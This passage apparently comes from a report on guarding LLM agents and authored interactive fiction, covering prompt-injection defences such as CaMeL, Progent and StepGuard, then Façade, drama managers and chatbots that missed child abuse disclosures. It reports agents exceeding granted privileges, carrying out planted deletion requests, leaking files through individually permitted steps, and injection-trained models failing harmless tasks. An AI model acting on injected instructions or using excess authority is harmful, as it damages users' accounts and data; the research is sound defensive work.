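Tool Filter completed 69 of the 97 tasks and PROVISO completed 85. Yan and colleagues attribute Tool Filter's lower total to its restriction of tools. The restriction is a particular problem for requests such as "do the jobs on the list my colleague emailed me", because the agent can't select the tools it needs until it has read the email, which it isn't supposed to trust.

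Results for CaMeL vary a good deal. *Kairos* (October 2026) tested an agent with CaMeL and found that 0.4% of attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 40.4% of its tasks. With Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules and leaves the agent free to change its plan, the same agent completed 82.1% of the tasks and 5.4% of attacks succeeded. Yet *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL nearly eliminates attacks while "maintaining comparable task performance".

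Much of the difference may come from the underlying model, which has to write a complete and correct program before seeing any of the data. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT with five models in June 2026, and utility was 26% in one pairing and 67% in another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's drawbacks will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. That seems likely, though better planning won't help with the colleague's list, because its contents have to stay out of the plan.

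Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that checks in code left utility steady or raised it. Both findings can be true if the loss of utility depends on what the developer forbids. An honest customer doesn't need an agent to cancel a flight that has already departed, so forbidding this doesn't make the agent less useful to them. But an agent is much less useful if it can't change its plan after reading an email.

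Benchmark results may also overstate how well written rules work. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that the policies for CaMeL and Progent encode the benchmark's full specification, including every tool. Companies add and change tools, so someone has to keep the rules up to date. Researchers also haven't attacked such systems very hard. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions security software checks, found only one published test in which attackers adapted to a policy-based monitor. That test used a single attack template against Progent, and the defence held.

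CaMeL's guarantee also has technical limits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that its plans are in a restricted form of Python, a language whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. Tracking that flow is still useful, the paper notes, because a sandbox, which confines a program to certain parts of a computer, won't stop confidential data from leaving in a plausible email if the program has permission to send email.

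Narrowing sometimes requires an extra action, as it did for the caretaker. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave agents the option of quitting in 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and high stakes. Mentioning the option raised the average safety score of 12 models by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and was almost as helpful as before, but its helpfulness score had been only 1.05 out of 3 to begin with. The researchers think that agents mostly quit tasks they would have botched. Because the model itself decides when to quit, the option improves average safety but doesn't guarantee it.

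### Guards that learn

To avoid these drawbacks, a developer can use a second model to judge each action. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to classify proposed tool calls as safe or unsafe, given the user's request and the agent's history. In August 2026, they tested it on an agent running Qwen3.6-35B, using AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, designed to resemble changing real-world conditions.

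| Benchmark | Successful attacks, without and with StepGuard | Utility, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1% → 1.2% | 89.7% → 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2% → 9.3% | 73.3% → 66.7% |

On AgentDojo, StepGuard let through about as many attacks as Tool Filter did in Yan and colleagues' tests, with no loss of utility. The agents differ, so the comparison isn't fair, but it suggests that safety doesn't have to come from taking tools away. PROVISO, another learned system, let through even fewer attacks than StepGuard, though its agent completed slightly fewer tasks. It had the unusual advantage of trying both courses of action in a copy of the environment before committing to one, which is rarely possible with real actions such as bank transfers.

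Nothing ensures that the learned guards will keep performing as they did in these tests. StepGuard missed almost eight times as many attacks on AgentDyn as on AgentDojo. Neither team tested its system against attackers who had adapted to it, and Zheng and colleagues state that theirs offers no formal guarantee. If each attempt has an independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. However, an agent with no payment function and no other way to access the money won't make a payment, however many times an attacker tries.

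The two approaches work well together. A developer can remove the tools a product never needs, set firm rules for the few actions that nobody can undo, and use a learned guard to check the rest.

### Does the harm lie in words or in authority?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that agent developers have been solving the wrong problem. Training a chatbot to refuse makes sense, they say, because the harm lies in the text and withholding the text prevents it. When an agent deletes an account, the command itself is harmless. The harm depends on how the authority the action uses, auth(a), compares with the authority the user granted, A. An action is over-privileged when auth(a) goes beyond A.

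According to this argument, training can't teach the model to respect A because A doesn't appear in the text the model reads, so a separate program with access to A has to check each action. Li and Zhao would judge an action by whether it does what the user intended, stays within the authority granted and is free of an attacker's control. A test that records only whether the model refused or complied can't detect an agent that completes the right task with far more access than it needed.

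They interpret three earlier studies as support. In one, a model trained to resist prompt injection carried out planted requests to delete an account in 78% of attacks of a certain type. The untrained model refused those requests. Models with such training also failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Another study found that even leading models without this training used only the privileges they needed in under 15% of requests. One reason is that a narrow tool requires the agent to specify a folder or an account, while a broad one often doesn't, so the broad one is easier to call.

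The last finding is strong evidence for limiting permissions, because it involves no attacker. The claim that training can't work is much weaker. A developer can write the user's permissions into the model's instructions, and then A appears in the text. In Hong and colleagues' tests, a stronger model broke such written rules far less often than a weaker one. StepGuard is also a trained model, and it blocked most attacks without losing utility on AgentDojo, although it runs outside the agent, where Li and Zhao want the check to be. *Bounded Agents* cites a large competition in which attacks on 13 leading models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time. Those rates are too high for a bank, but they are evidence against the idea that models can learn only superficial cues.

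An agent can also do harm while staying within its granted authority. *guardscope* lists several papers that report attacks of this kind. Even without an attacker, an agent permitted to pay an invoice can pay the wrong amount. Least privilege limits the possible harm, but the agent's judgement still matters within that limit.

Specifying A is also difficult, and Li and Zhao list it first among their open problems. "Refund this ticket" is fairly clear about what the agent may do, while "sort out my inbox" could mean anything from archiving newsletters to resigning from a committee. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same action may be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. It lists the information a perfect check would need, including which piece of text caused the agent to act, and accepts that perfect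 checks may not exist. If developers use a language model to infer what the user meant to allow, they again have to measure an error rate.

Li and Zhao's contrast with chatbots is also too simple. They treat the harm in a text as depending on the text alone, but it can also depend on the context. "I wouldn't know anything about that, I was in the boiler room" is harmless on its own, but not when the caretaker says it to a child who has just described being hit. Their argument is persuasive for payments, deletions and other actions with a clear owner. It offers little to the mystery publisher, whose product mainly generates text and whose original worries, such as sexual content or lock-picking advice, have little to do with authority.

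### Permitted steps, forbidden results

An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to email people outside the company. It can then leak the file by reading it and emailing its contents, and an allowlist that checks each tool separately will allow both steps.

A shield can prevent this if its states include what the agent has already done. Once the agent has opened the file, the shield blocks all outside email, including unrelated messages such as a lunch invitation. CaMeL's tags are more precise because they stay attached to the confidential text, so the agent can still send other messages. With either method, a user who wants to send the file to her accountant needs an exception.

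Harm can also accumulate in small amounts. A limit of £100 per payment doesn't prevent 50 payments of £100, so the program has to keep a running total. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that translates each proposed action into logic and checks it against fixed rules. Their scenarios included a transfer that the agent could split into several steps. No attack succeeded in these scenarios, and the system blocked no legitimate action. The researchers state that the system's guarantee assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the agent can't alter the rules.

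When nobody can write the rule exactly, a developer can try to estimate the accumulated risk. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent one risk budget for a whole task. Each risky step uses up part of it, and the system samples possible outcomes of the next step, focusing mostly on the worst. With Llama 3 70B, this cut the success rate from 45.5% to 14.0% for attacks delivered through material that the agent reads. Sampling can miss a rare disaster, so the method only estimates risk and can't guarantee safety.

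Using several agents together creates another gap, because one may be able to read a sensitive file while another can send email. Rules that limit each agent separately don't stop the two from leaking the file together, unless the rules also control what the agents can tell each other.

### When people approve without reading

In difficult cases, many of these systems pause the agent and ask the user whether to allow the action. This works if the user reads the request, but someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a week tends to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

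Learned guards could give users many more false warnings than real ones. On 100 agent runs that people had checked by hand, StepGuard caught 88% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. If those rates held in ordinary use and one run in 100 was unsafe, 10,000 runs would produce 88 real warnings and 2,376 false ones. If every warning went to the user, only about one in 28 would be real, and it would look much like the false ones.

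Benchmark results can hide this drawback. *Bounded Agents* reports utility first with every action that needs approval denied, then with a simulated person approving those actions. The simulated person doesn't get tired or click "allow" while distracted, so the second figure shows how useful the agent could be with an attentive user but gives little indication of how safe it would be with a real one.

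Developers can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about actions that are hard to undo. A plan-then-execute agent can show its whole plan before it starts, so the user reads one request instead of twelve. For some users, approval requests shouldn't be the final safeguard. A thirteen-year-old who wants the next chapter of the mystery will press "allow" whatever the request is for, so the publisher would do better to leave the purchase function out of the agent and sell chapters through a parent's account.

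## Matching free text to authored actions

A publisher can leave the purchase function out of the mystery app, but a child with a text box can still ask for the next chapter or type anything else. If the caretaker character has only forty written answers, the software must pick the one that fits what the child typed, if any does. The child can see only approved answers, but the matching determines whether she sees the right one at the right moment.

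### How a text adventure reads a command

Text adventures of the 1970s and 1980s, such as *Colossal Cave Adventure* and *Zork*, did this matching with a program called a parser. Suppose the mystery app used one, and the player typed "open the cabinet with the brass key".

1. The parser splits the sentence into words and looks each one up in its dictionary. If it finds a word it doesn't know, it stops and prints an error message.
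2. It compares the words with its grammar patterns and finds one that fits, "open [thing] with [thing]".
3. It works out which objects the player means and whether they are within reach.
4. It runs the routine that a programmer wrote for "open". The routine checks that the key fits, records that the cabinet is open and prints the author's description of what is inside.

If any step fails, there is no match and the story doesn't change. This design is cautious, but it can be maddening to play. If the programmer covered "open" but forgot "unlock", a player standing at the right cabinet with the right key has to try one verb after another. Players call this the guess-the-verb problem.

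*Designing Open Dialogue Systems for LLM-Based NPCs* (McKee, Savage and Hemovich, 2026) calls the freedom of games with typed commands an illusion, because the program accepts only the commands its parser recognises. A menu may look more restrictive but permit just as much. *Dragon Quest* (1986) replaced typed commands with menus because consoles had no keyboards, and computer adventure games began to do the same with *Maniac Mansion* in 1987. Lists of options then became the norm for conversations in games.

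### Façade and its thirty kinds of remark

*Façade*, which Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern released in 2005, went back to typed input. The player visits Grace and Trip, a couple whose marriage is falling apart, and can type anything to them at any time. They answer with lines that actors recorded in advance.

Mateas and Stern explain in *Natural Language Understanding in Façade* that the software ignores most of a sentence's literal meaning and looks for its social effect. It sorts each remark into one or more of about 30 "discourse acts", such as agreeing, criticising, flirting, giving advice or mentioning an object in the room. For example, one rule finds "hello" anywhere in the text and marks a greeting, a second finds "Grace" and identifies who is meant, and a third combines the two into "greet Grace". Another rule cancels neighbouring negatives, so that "you are not bad" counts as "you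 are good". To write the rules, the designers went through about 9,000 stock phrases and sorted the 1,000 or so that suited the drama. A catch-all act covers any remark that no rule matches.

A second stage chooses how Grace and Trip react, partly according to the current "beat", a small authored unit of the drama. In *Beyond Story Graphs*, Mateas describes how the software selects the next beat. Each beat has preconditions, such as a topic that must already have come up. The software discards the beats whose preconditions fail and, from the rest, keeps those with the highest priority. It then draws one at random, favouring beats with larger weights and beats whose effects suit the author's planned rise in tension. If two beats remain that suit the plan equally well, and the first has three times the weight of the second, the software picks the first about three times in four. When the player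 strays too far from what a beat was written for, the software abandons that beat and selects another.

Grace and Trip can only speak recorded lines, however strange the player's remark. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.6*, describes a player who pretended to be a zombie and said only "Brains!!" all evening. When he answered the phone that way, Trip's mother decided she had the wrong number, and the drama continued.

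### How often Façade misread its players

In *Evaluating a Conversation-Centered Interactive Drama*, Mehta, Dow and colleagues (2007) measured the misreadings with 12 players. Each played three versions of the drama. In two of them, players could speak, and a hidden person stood in for the speech recogniser. The researchers compared the players' remarks with the discourse acts the software logged.

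| Result | Share of remarks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73% | "Grace, how are you" became a greeting to Grace |
| Wrong act | 9% | "What's with the sticky notes?" became a greeting to Trip |
| Nothing recognised | 7% | "Grace, needs to feel loved" produced no act |
| Contradictory acts | 3% | "No, it is fine" became both agreement and disagreement |
| Typing problems | 5% | "you are rigth" |

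The published shares add up to 97%. Wardrip-Fruin reports that Mateas and Stern themselves estimated a failure rate of about 30%, close to the study's result.

Players minded some errors much more than others. When the software found both a positive and a negative act in a remark, it usually responded to the negative one because quarrels make better drama. It could therefore treat a player's defense of Grace's decorating as an insult. Timing caused a similar problem in about 1% of exchanges. In one case, Grace asked whether the player blamed her for everything while the player was typing "ok" to agree with Trip, and the software treated the "ok" as a reply to Grace.

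When the software didn't recognise a player's remark, a character would often say something like "Uh huh… Anyway…" and move on. Players tended to explain this away, for instance by deciding that Trip had something on his mind. Mehta and colleagues therefore suggested that the software should treat a contradictory interpretation as a failure to recognise the remark. Mateas and Stern had instead written permissive rules, because they wanted characters to respond in interesting ways to a wide range of remarks rather than frequently reply "huh?".

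### What language models change

A language model can treat "did you lock up last night?" and "was the cabinet shut?" as roughly the same question without anyone writing a rule for either. This removes most of the guess-the-verb problem, but it doesn't help when the author has written no action that fits.

In *Hybrid Dialogue Management for Task-Oriented Dialogue in Video Games*, Akoury and Iyyer tried the idea on *Disco Elysium*, a detective game in which players normally choose their lines from a list. They replaced the list with a text box. A language model received the conversation so far, the hidden options and the player's text, and had to name the matching option or reply in character to steer the player towards one. Another model, GPT-4-Turbo, played the detective in 90 quests. After five failed attempts to match a line, GPT-4-Turbo could see the list.

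| Matcher | Quests completed | Average attempts per match |
|---|---|---|
| Random option | 43.0% | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 67.4% | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.9% | 1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 76.2% | 1 |

These completion rates are a poor measure of matching accuracy, which the study didn't measure directly. A quest needed only 3.5 lines from the player on average, and the conversations often looped back and gave the player a second chance, so even random matching completed 43% of quests.

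The two weaker models scored highest, partly because they matched almost anything. When the researchers typed that the detective had a hangover and couldn't remember who he was, both models chose "Look at the stuffed bird". GPT-4o was too strict and often rejected reasonable matches. Akoury and Iyyer acknowledge that the test doesn't measure the quality of a match and that they need human players. In early trials people enjoyed the system, though one called it "pigheaded" for pushing so hard towards the existing options. Current models would very likely match better, but a designer still has to decide how loose a match to accept.

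The hybrid also weakens the guarantee about what words the player sees. If the player whistles to get the cafeteria manager's attention and no option fits, the model makes up a reply in which the manager tells the detective to say what he wants, and no editor has read that line. A publisher who wants to vouch for every word would have to write these replies in advance as well.

When a player types an action in Hidden Door, a storytelling game first released publicly in August 2025, the game responds with a new set of choices, and the player picks one. A language model writes both the story and the choices, so the actions aren't authored in the way *Façade*'s are. Bicking (2025), who reviewed the release, assumed that the extra step was a form of moderation. When he typed that he summoned an ancient demon, the game offered variations on calling a "mythical creature". It didn't let him tear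 out a monster's heart, but it later let him choke a character to death with a compass.

The extra step could work better in an authored story. If the mystery app showed the player the three approved questions closest to what she typed, she could reject a misreading before the caretaker took offence at it. But she would also see how crudely the software had interpreted her words, which *Façade*'s players disliked. When one of them suggested that the couple talk in private, Grace complained that the player was calling her uncommunicative, and the conversation stopped feeling real.

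### When a child discloses abuse

Matching can fail in two ways. The child may get an approved line that doesn't fit what she typed, which is usually just odd in a mystery story. Or she may get no answer, either because nobody wrote one or because the software didn't find it. *Façade*'s players forgave the silence and came up with reasons for it. A child who has just typed that her father hit her may also come up with a reason, such as that the caretaker doesn't believe her.

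A missed disclosure can look like a wrong match, because the software falls back on a friendly line meant for something milder. For the BBC's *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* (2018), journalists tested Woebot and Wysa, two mental health chatbots that app stores rated as suitable for children, by posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot replied that this showed "how much you care about connection" and called that "really kind of beautiful". Wysa suggested a psychologist and then displayed a cartoon whale with the words "keep swimming". Neither told the user to seek emergency help.

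Both apps directed users to emergency services when a message suggested self-harm, so they already had a suitable response to a crisis, but the software failed to select it when messages described abuse. Woebot's makers added the BBC's phrases to their software and began checking that users were over 18. Wysa's makers promised updates and kept their service open to teenagers. They said that no software could detect every disclosure, but that they could ensure Wysa didn't increase the risk of self-harm even when it misread a message.

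That defence works only if approved replies are harmless in every context, and the BBC's test gives reason to doubt that they are. After the tester described making herself sick, Wysa asked what she was looking forward to. She answered "throwing up", and Wysa said it was nice to learn what made her happy.

### What testers have found since

Later tests provide less evidence about scripted replies in particular. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health*, a trial published in 2026, reports that Woebot has left the market. Wysa's makers once described a system in which AI interprets the user's message and a decision tree then picks the reply from a library (Business Age's *Why we built an AI to tackle the mental health crisis*). By 2026, testers were classing Wysa as an app that uses generative AI.

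Those testers were working on *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), Common Sense Media's assessment with psychiatrists at Stanford. Between January and April 2026 they had more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps, posing as users aged 8 to 15. In one conversation with Wysa's consumer app, a tester mentioned vomiting, extreme exercise and red marks on the knuckles, which are a known sign of bulimia. Wysa asked how the user felt about the changes in running and eating. It started its crisis procedure only after a tester named a laxative, so a teenager would have had to guess the word.

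In a broader test with similarly poor results, Pichowicz and colleagues sent 29 commercial chatbot apps simulated messages based on a standard scale of suicide risk. According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, none gave an adequate response. Fifteen met a looser standard. The other 14 failed that too, most often because they gave no emergency contact details or didn't detect that the risk was growing.

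Wysa's *The Role of AI in Mental Health Crises* appears more encouraging. Of 19,950 users, 1,038 had a recorded crisis within a year. The AI detected 82% of these crises, which the users then confirmed, and users reported the other 18% themselves. Wysa (2024) announced the result as AI detecting 82% of users in crisis, but the data can't support that. The count excludes users whose messages the software missed and who didn't ask for help in another way, so the figure would be the same however many of them there were.

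### Escape routes to human help

The usual remedy is an authored action that directs users out of the conversation to a helpline or a person. Wysa has an always-visible SOS button that connects users to local crisis lines, and its software also prompts users to seek help when it detects distress.

A developer can guarantee that the button works by checking that every screen has it and that it always opens the right page, whatever the user has typed. The automatic prompt depends on the software recognising an emergency, so the developer can only measure how often it succeeds. The prompt is still needed because a child may not realise that what is happening to her is an emergency. In Wysa's data, users started only 18% of the recorded crisis responses themselves, although some other users might have pressed the button if the software hadn't prompted them first.

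A publisher should accept much looser matches for disclosures than for questions about the cabinet. Suppose one in 1,000 of the mystery app's 50,000 daily sessions contains a disclosure. A detector that catches 90% of them misses five children a day. A looser setting that catches 98% misses one, but if it also wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions, about 1,000 children a day see a help screen they didn't need. That seems acceptable because they can close the screen and carry on, unless it appears so often that children learn to close it without reading it.

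What the software does after detecting a crisis matters as much as detecting it. When Wysa detected a possible crisis, it showed a confirmation prompt that included the option "You misunderstood". When Common Sense Media's testers chose that option, the app moved on to another topic. Letting the player correct the software is sensible when it has misread a question about keys, but a frightened child may use the same option to take back something true. The help should therefore stay on the screen whatever the child picks.

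A helpline number also leaves the child to make the call, and some of the consumer apps told users to contact a crisis line without giving a number. Common Sense Media rated two school services, Alongside and Sonar, much safer because people act on their alerts. In simulated crises, staff phoned the child's guardian within 15 minutes. Recognising risk is still a weak point even in these services, since Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

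Calling a parent is also the wrong response if the child is in danger at home. Sonar's staff can decide not to call, but a program that automatically phones the registered guardian might report a child's words to the father who hit her. A small publisher has no such staff, so it probably does better to refer children to a helpline whose staff can make that decision.

The publisher could avoid missed disclosures by going back to buttons, which give a child no way to mention her father. But she would be no safer at home and would have one fewer place to tell someone.

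## Drama managers and how they steer a story

Matching a remark to an approved reply determines what the caretaker says next, but not where the story goes. In the 31-page mystery, the author's arrows set the story's course. If players can wander round the school and question people in any order, nobody can draw all the arrows, so a drama manager has to keep the story on course, as the off-stage director did in the bus-station experiment.

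Developers of the kind of drama manager that researchers have tested most must supply a list of important events, a set of interventions, a guess at how players behave, and a formula for scoring finished stories. An algorithm then works out when to intervene.

### Events and their order

Most of the experiments use *Anchorhead*, a text game by Michael Gentry in the style of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft. The player has just arrived in a secretive town where her husband has inherited a mansion. *Search-Based Drama Management in the Interactive Fiction Anchorhead* (Nelson and Mateas, 2005) turned the second day of the game into a self-contained story with two subplots. In one, the player finds a safe with a puzzle box inside and ends up looking through a telescope at an evil god approaching Earth on a comet. In the other, she gives a homeless man a flask of liquor to get him talking and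 learns the secrets of her husband's family.

The manager receives the story only as a sequence of plot points. To find the safe, the player enters a room, reads its description, searches a bookshelf and takes down the right book, but the game sends the manager just one message, "found safe". Nelson, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Declarative Optimization-Based Drama Management*, assume that a list of such messages is enough to judge how good the story was.

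Ordering constraints record what the game makes possible. The player can open the safe only after finding it and learning the combination. She can ask the homeless man about William, a child who supposedly died soon after birth, once she has learned from any one of three earlier events that William existed. Together the plot points and constraints form a plot graph. Unlike an arrow in a branching story graph, an arrow from A to B in a plot graph means only that A must come before B, and any number of other events may come between them. Five unconstrained events can happen in 120 orders, and requiring one of them to precede another still leaves 60.

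Developers have to decide how finely to divide the story into plot points. A conversation could be a single plot point, or it could have one for each topic or each line. Nelson and Mateas advise including every event the author might want to change and every event that matters to the quality of the story. The manager can't detect or prevent an event that is left out. More detail gives the manager more control, but it slows the calculation and makes the important events harder to pick out among trivial ones.

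### What each intervention can promise

The manager has five ways to affect a plot point. (Nelson and Mateas add a sixth action, which ends the game.)

| Action | Effect on the plot point | Example from *Anchorhead* |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | It happens now | The homeless man volunteers his past |
| Deny | It can never happen | The bookcase hiding the safe becomes an ordinary bookcase |
| Temporarily deny | It can't happen for now | The shopkeeper won't part with an amulet |
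| Re-enable | It can happen again | The safe turns up somewhere the player hasn't been |
| Hint | It becomes more likely | The homeless man mentions where a key is |

Suppose three events could come next in the school mystery: the player finds the keys behind the boiler, talks to the losing captain, or notices mud on the coach's shoes. The usual model of the player gives each event a weight, and the chance of an event is its weight divided by the total. With equal weights, each event has a chance of one third. Roberts and Isbell explain that a hint multiplies one of the weights. If the caretaker hints at the keys and this multiplies their weight by five, the chance of finding them next rises to 5/(5 + 1 + 1), or five sevenths, and the chance of each other event falls to one seventh.

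No hint can make that outcome certain. A hint that multiplied the weight by 1,000 would still leave about one player in 500 doing something else. The multiplier is also an assumption about players, and a child who dislikes being told where to go may avoid the boiler room because of the hint. But if the manager denies the keys, their chance is zero for every player, and if it causes the discovery, the chance is one. Only those two actions can support a guarantee, and a temporary denial supports one only until the manager reverses it.

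The difference between a hint and a cause can be subtle. In *Integrating Drama Management into an Adventure Game*, Sullivan, Chen and Mateas describe a manager that can drop a note at the player's feet. They class this as a hint because the player may not pick it up.

Causing or denying an event works only if the game can do it believably. A safe can disappear before the player has seen it, but not while she is turning the dial. The homeless man can't start a conversation when she is on the other side of town, so Nelson and Mateas allowed some actions only after events that happen in the right place. They also preferred temporary denials to permanent ones. If denying an event improves 90% of stories, a manager that has denied it permanently can't bring it back in the other 10%.

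Permanent denial is an advantage for a publisher worried about harm, but the simplest way to deny an event to everyone is to leave it out of the game. Denying events during play is useful for those that are harmful only in some stories, such as the coach's request to keep a secret after a lift home.

### Scoring a story and searching ahead

The author doesn't tell the manager when to use these actions. Instead she writes an evaluation function, which gives every finished story a score:

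score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Each f is a feature of the story, measured from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the author gives it. Nelson and Mateas used seven features for *Anchorhead*. One is high when consecutive events happen in the same place, because constant walking is dull. Another is high when consecutive events concern the same thing, as when a player finds the safe and then looks for its combination. A third measures whether earlier events gave the player a reason to care about later ones. Two more are high when the story mixes the subplots early and stays with one towards the end. The last two, "choices" and "manipulativity", measure how much freedom the manager leaves the player and how noticeable its interventions are.

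Peter Weyhrauch developed Bates's original proposal in a 1997 dissertation. His manager plans much as a chess program does, by searching through each action it could take, each event that could follow, each action it could take after that, and so on to the end of the story. A chess program plans for its opponent's most damaging reply, but a player isn't trying to ruin the story, so the manager averages over her possible moves, weighted by how likely each one is. Computer scientists call this expectimax search.

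In the school mystery, suppose that stories score 0.9 on average if the player finds the keys next, 0.6 if she talks to the captain, and 0.3 if she notices the shoes. The last column below subtracts an invented penalty for intervening: 0.05 for a hint, 0.1 for a denial and 0.2 for causing an event.

| Manager's action | Expected score | Less the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.60 | 0.60 |
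| Hint at the keys | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Deny the shoes | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Cause the player to find the keys | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, the manager should make the best event happen at every step. With the penalty, a hint is the best choice, but it leaves a one-in-seven chance of the worst branch. If the stories scoring 0.3 were harmful, a shield would block the shoes regardless of the effect on the average score, while expectimax would allow the risk because the other stories make up for it.

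The search soon becomes too large. If the manager has five options at each step and the player has four, there are 20 combinations per step, 8,000 over three steps and more than 10²⁰ over 16. Weyhrauch tested his manager on *Tea for Three*, a cut-down version of an Infocom detective game, and used the story's symmetries to fit the whole search into a table of about 2.7 million entries. Nelson and Mateas estimated that a table for *Anchorhead* would need hundreds of millions of entries.

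Weyhrauch also tried a shortcut called SAS+, which searches a few steps ahead, finishes the story at random many times and averages the scores. On *Tea for Three*, the average story managed this way scored better than 97% of unmanaged ones, compared with 99% for the full search.

The shortcut worked much less well on *Anchorhead*. Nelson and Mateas generated 10,000 unmanaged stories with a simulated player that picked possible events at random, then ran 100 managed stories, giving SAS+ two seconds for each decision. The average managed story scored better than only 64% of unmanaged ones. When they let the manager cause, temporarily deny and re-enable every plot point, its stories became worse than unmanaged ones.

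A full search could not have made the stories worse on average, since doing nothing was always an option. SAS+ could make them worse because it estimated each action's value by assuming that the manager would do nothing afterwards, except that denied events could become possible again. It therefore had no proper way to plan to deny an event now and re-enable it six events later, so the extra actions gave it more ways to make mistakes.

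### Learning a policy before the game starts

Nelson and colleagues did the calculation in a training period before the game, rather than during it. They treated drama management as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of decisions under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. A solution, called a policy, assigns an action to every state to maximize the expected total reward.

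In a managed story, the state is everything that has happened so far, in order, including the manager's actions. The available actions are the five in the table and doing nothing. The transition probabilities come from the ordering constraints and the model of the player, and the reward is the author's score at the end.

A story has far too many possible states to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the value of each one. They ran it through thousands of simulated stories, adjusting its estimate for each state towards its estimate for the next. The real score of each finished story gradually corrected the estimates for the states leading up to it. During the game, the manager picks the action that leads to the state with the highest estimate, which takes almost no time.

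The researchers got better results when they trained the manager against a simulated player that sometimes tried to spoil the story. The player moves to next state s with probability proportional to e^(αV(s)), where V(s) is the manager's own estimate of the state's value. (The full formula has another factor for events that the manager has hinted at.) A negative α makes the player hostile and a positive one makes it helpful. If the two next states have values of 0.8 and 0.4 and α is −5, the player picks the lower-valued one 88% of the time.

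The table compares the methods when the player in the final test explores at random. Each figure is the percentage of unmanaged stories that scored worse than the average managed story.

| Method | *Tea for Three* | *Anchorhead*, one subplot |
|---|---|---|
| SAS+ search | 96.3% | 42.5% |
| Trained with a random player | 81.2% | 80.4% |
| Trained with a partly hostile player | 91.3% | 82.8% |

Search remained the best method for the simpler story but did not help with the *Anchorhead* subplot, apparently because a few early events largely decide how good that subplot will be. Unmanaged stories fell into three clusters, bad, middling and good, and search did not change this. Ordinary training almost eliminated the bad cluster. Training with the partly hostile player merged the stories into a single cluster near the top, and the important decisions had apparently been made by the fifth or sixth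 plot point. A search that looks only a little way ahead misses such turning points, just as a simple filter misses the step into Trapped.

Training against a hostile player doesn't make the policy a shield, because the training explores only a sample of the possible stories and nothing checks the rest. Too much hostility in training can also hurt performance. On a larger version of *Anchorhead*, a policy trained only against a hostile player did poorly, presumably because the players it then met weren't hostile.

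No method did particularly well on that larger version, which included both subplots, when limited to interventions that a real game could plausibly carry out. Giving the drama manager full powers to intervene raised the learned policy's scores a great deal, but the researchers read the resulting stories and found them nearly all the same.

### Aiming for a spread of stories

An author may want players to experience a variety of stories rather than the same excellent one every time. In *Targeting Specific Distributions of Trajectories in MDPs*, Roberts, Nelson and colleagues (2006) replaced the reward with a target distribution, which specifies how often each complete story should occur. The manager then chooses among its actions at random, with probabilities calculated to make the stories players experience match those frequencies as closely as possible.

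For example, suppose the player is equally likely to find the keys next or talk to the captain. A hint that multiplies the weight of the keys by five raises their chance from 1/2 to 5/6. If the author wants the keys to come first in 60% of stories, the manager should give the hint 30% of the time, because 0.3 × 5/6 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.6. If she wants 90%, hinting in every story is not enough, so the manager has to cause the discovery in 40% of stories and hint in the rest. If she wants the keys never to come first, the manager has to deny them to the player every time.

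For a whole story, the algorithm gathers possible stories into a tree, gives each ending its target probability and works backwards, solving this kind of problem at every branch. Some targets are impossible with the actions available, so the manager can only approximate them. *A globally optimal algorithm for TTD-MDPs* (Bhat, Roberts and colleagues, 2007) later presented a method that provably gets as close as possible, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Guaranteeing overall closeness to the target is weaker than ruling out a specific event, and the calculation requires an accurate model of the player.

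Roberts and colleagues tested the idea on *Anchorhead* with 29 plot points and 90 manager actions. They set the target for every story scoring below 0.55 to zero and made higher-scoring stories somewhat more likely than lower ones. The tree could hold only a sample of the possible stories, so the simulated player often did something that wasn't in it, and the results depended on how the manager responded. If the manager did nothing for the rest of the story, poor stories became more common than with no manager. If it switched to SAS+ instead, almost no story scored below 0.55, and the rest covered a good range.

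Later results were more favorable to search. In 2008, Nelson and Mateas pointed out in *Another Look at Search-Based Drama Management* that the target method was itself a kind of search that stored its results. They let an ordinary search run in the background, assuming a minute between plot points, and it scored almost exactly as well as the target method did with a tree of 1.5 million stories. They tested it on *Anchorhead* with the drama manager's full powers, the same setting in which the two-second search had failed, so too little search time had been a large part of the problem.

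### Does maximising a score destroy agency?

Roberts and colleagues objected more broadly to maximising a score. They argued that a manager powerful enough to bring about the same top-rated story every time would be succeeding by that measure, and that any remaining variety would come from the player's unpredictability. The nearly identical *Anchorhead* stories were good evidence for this.

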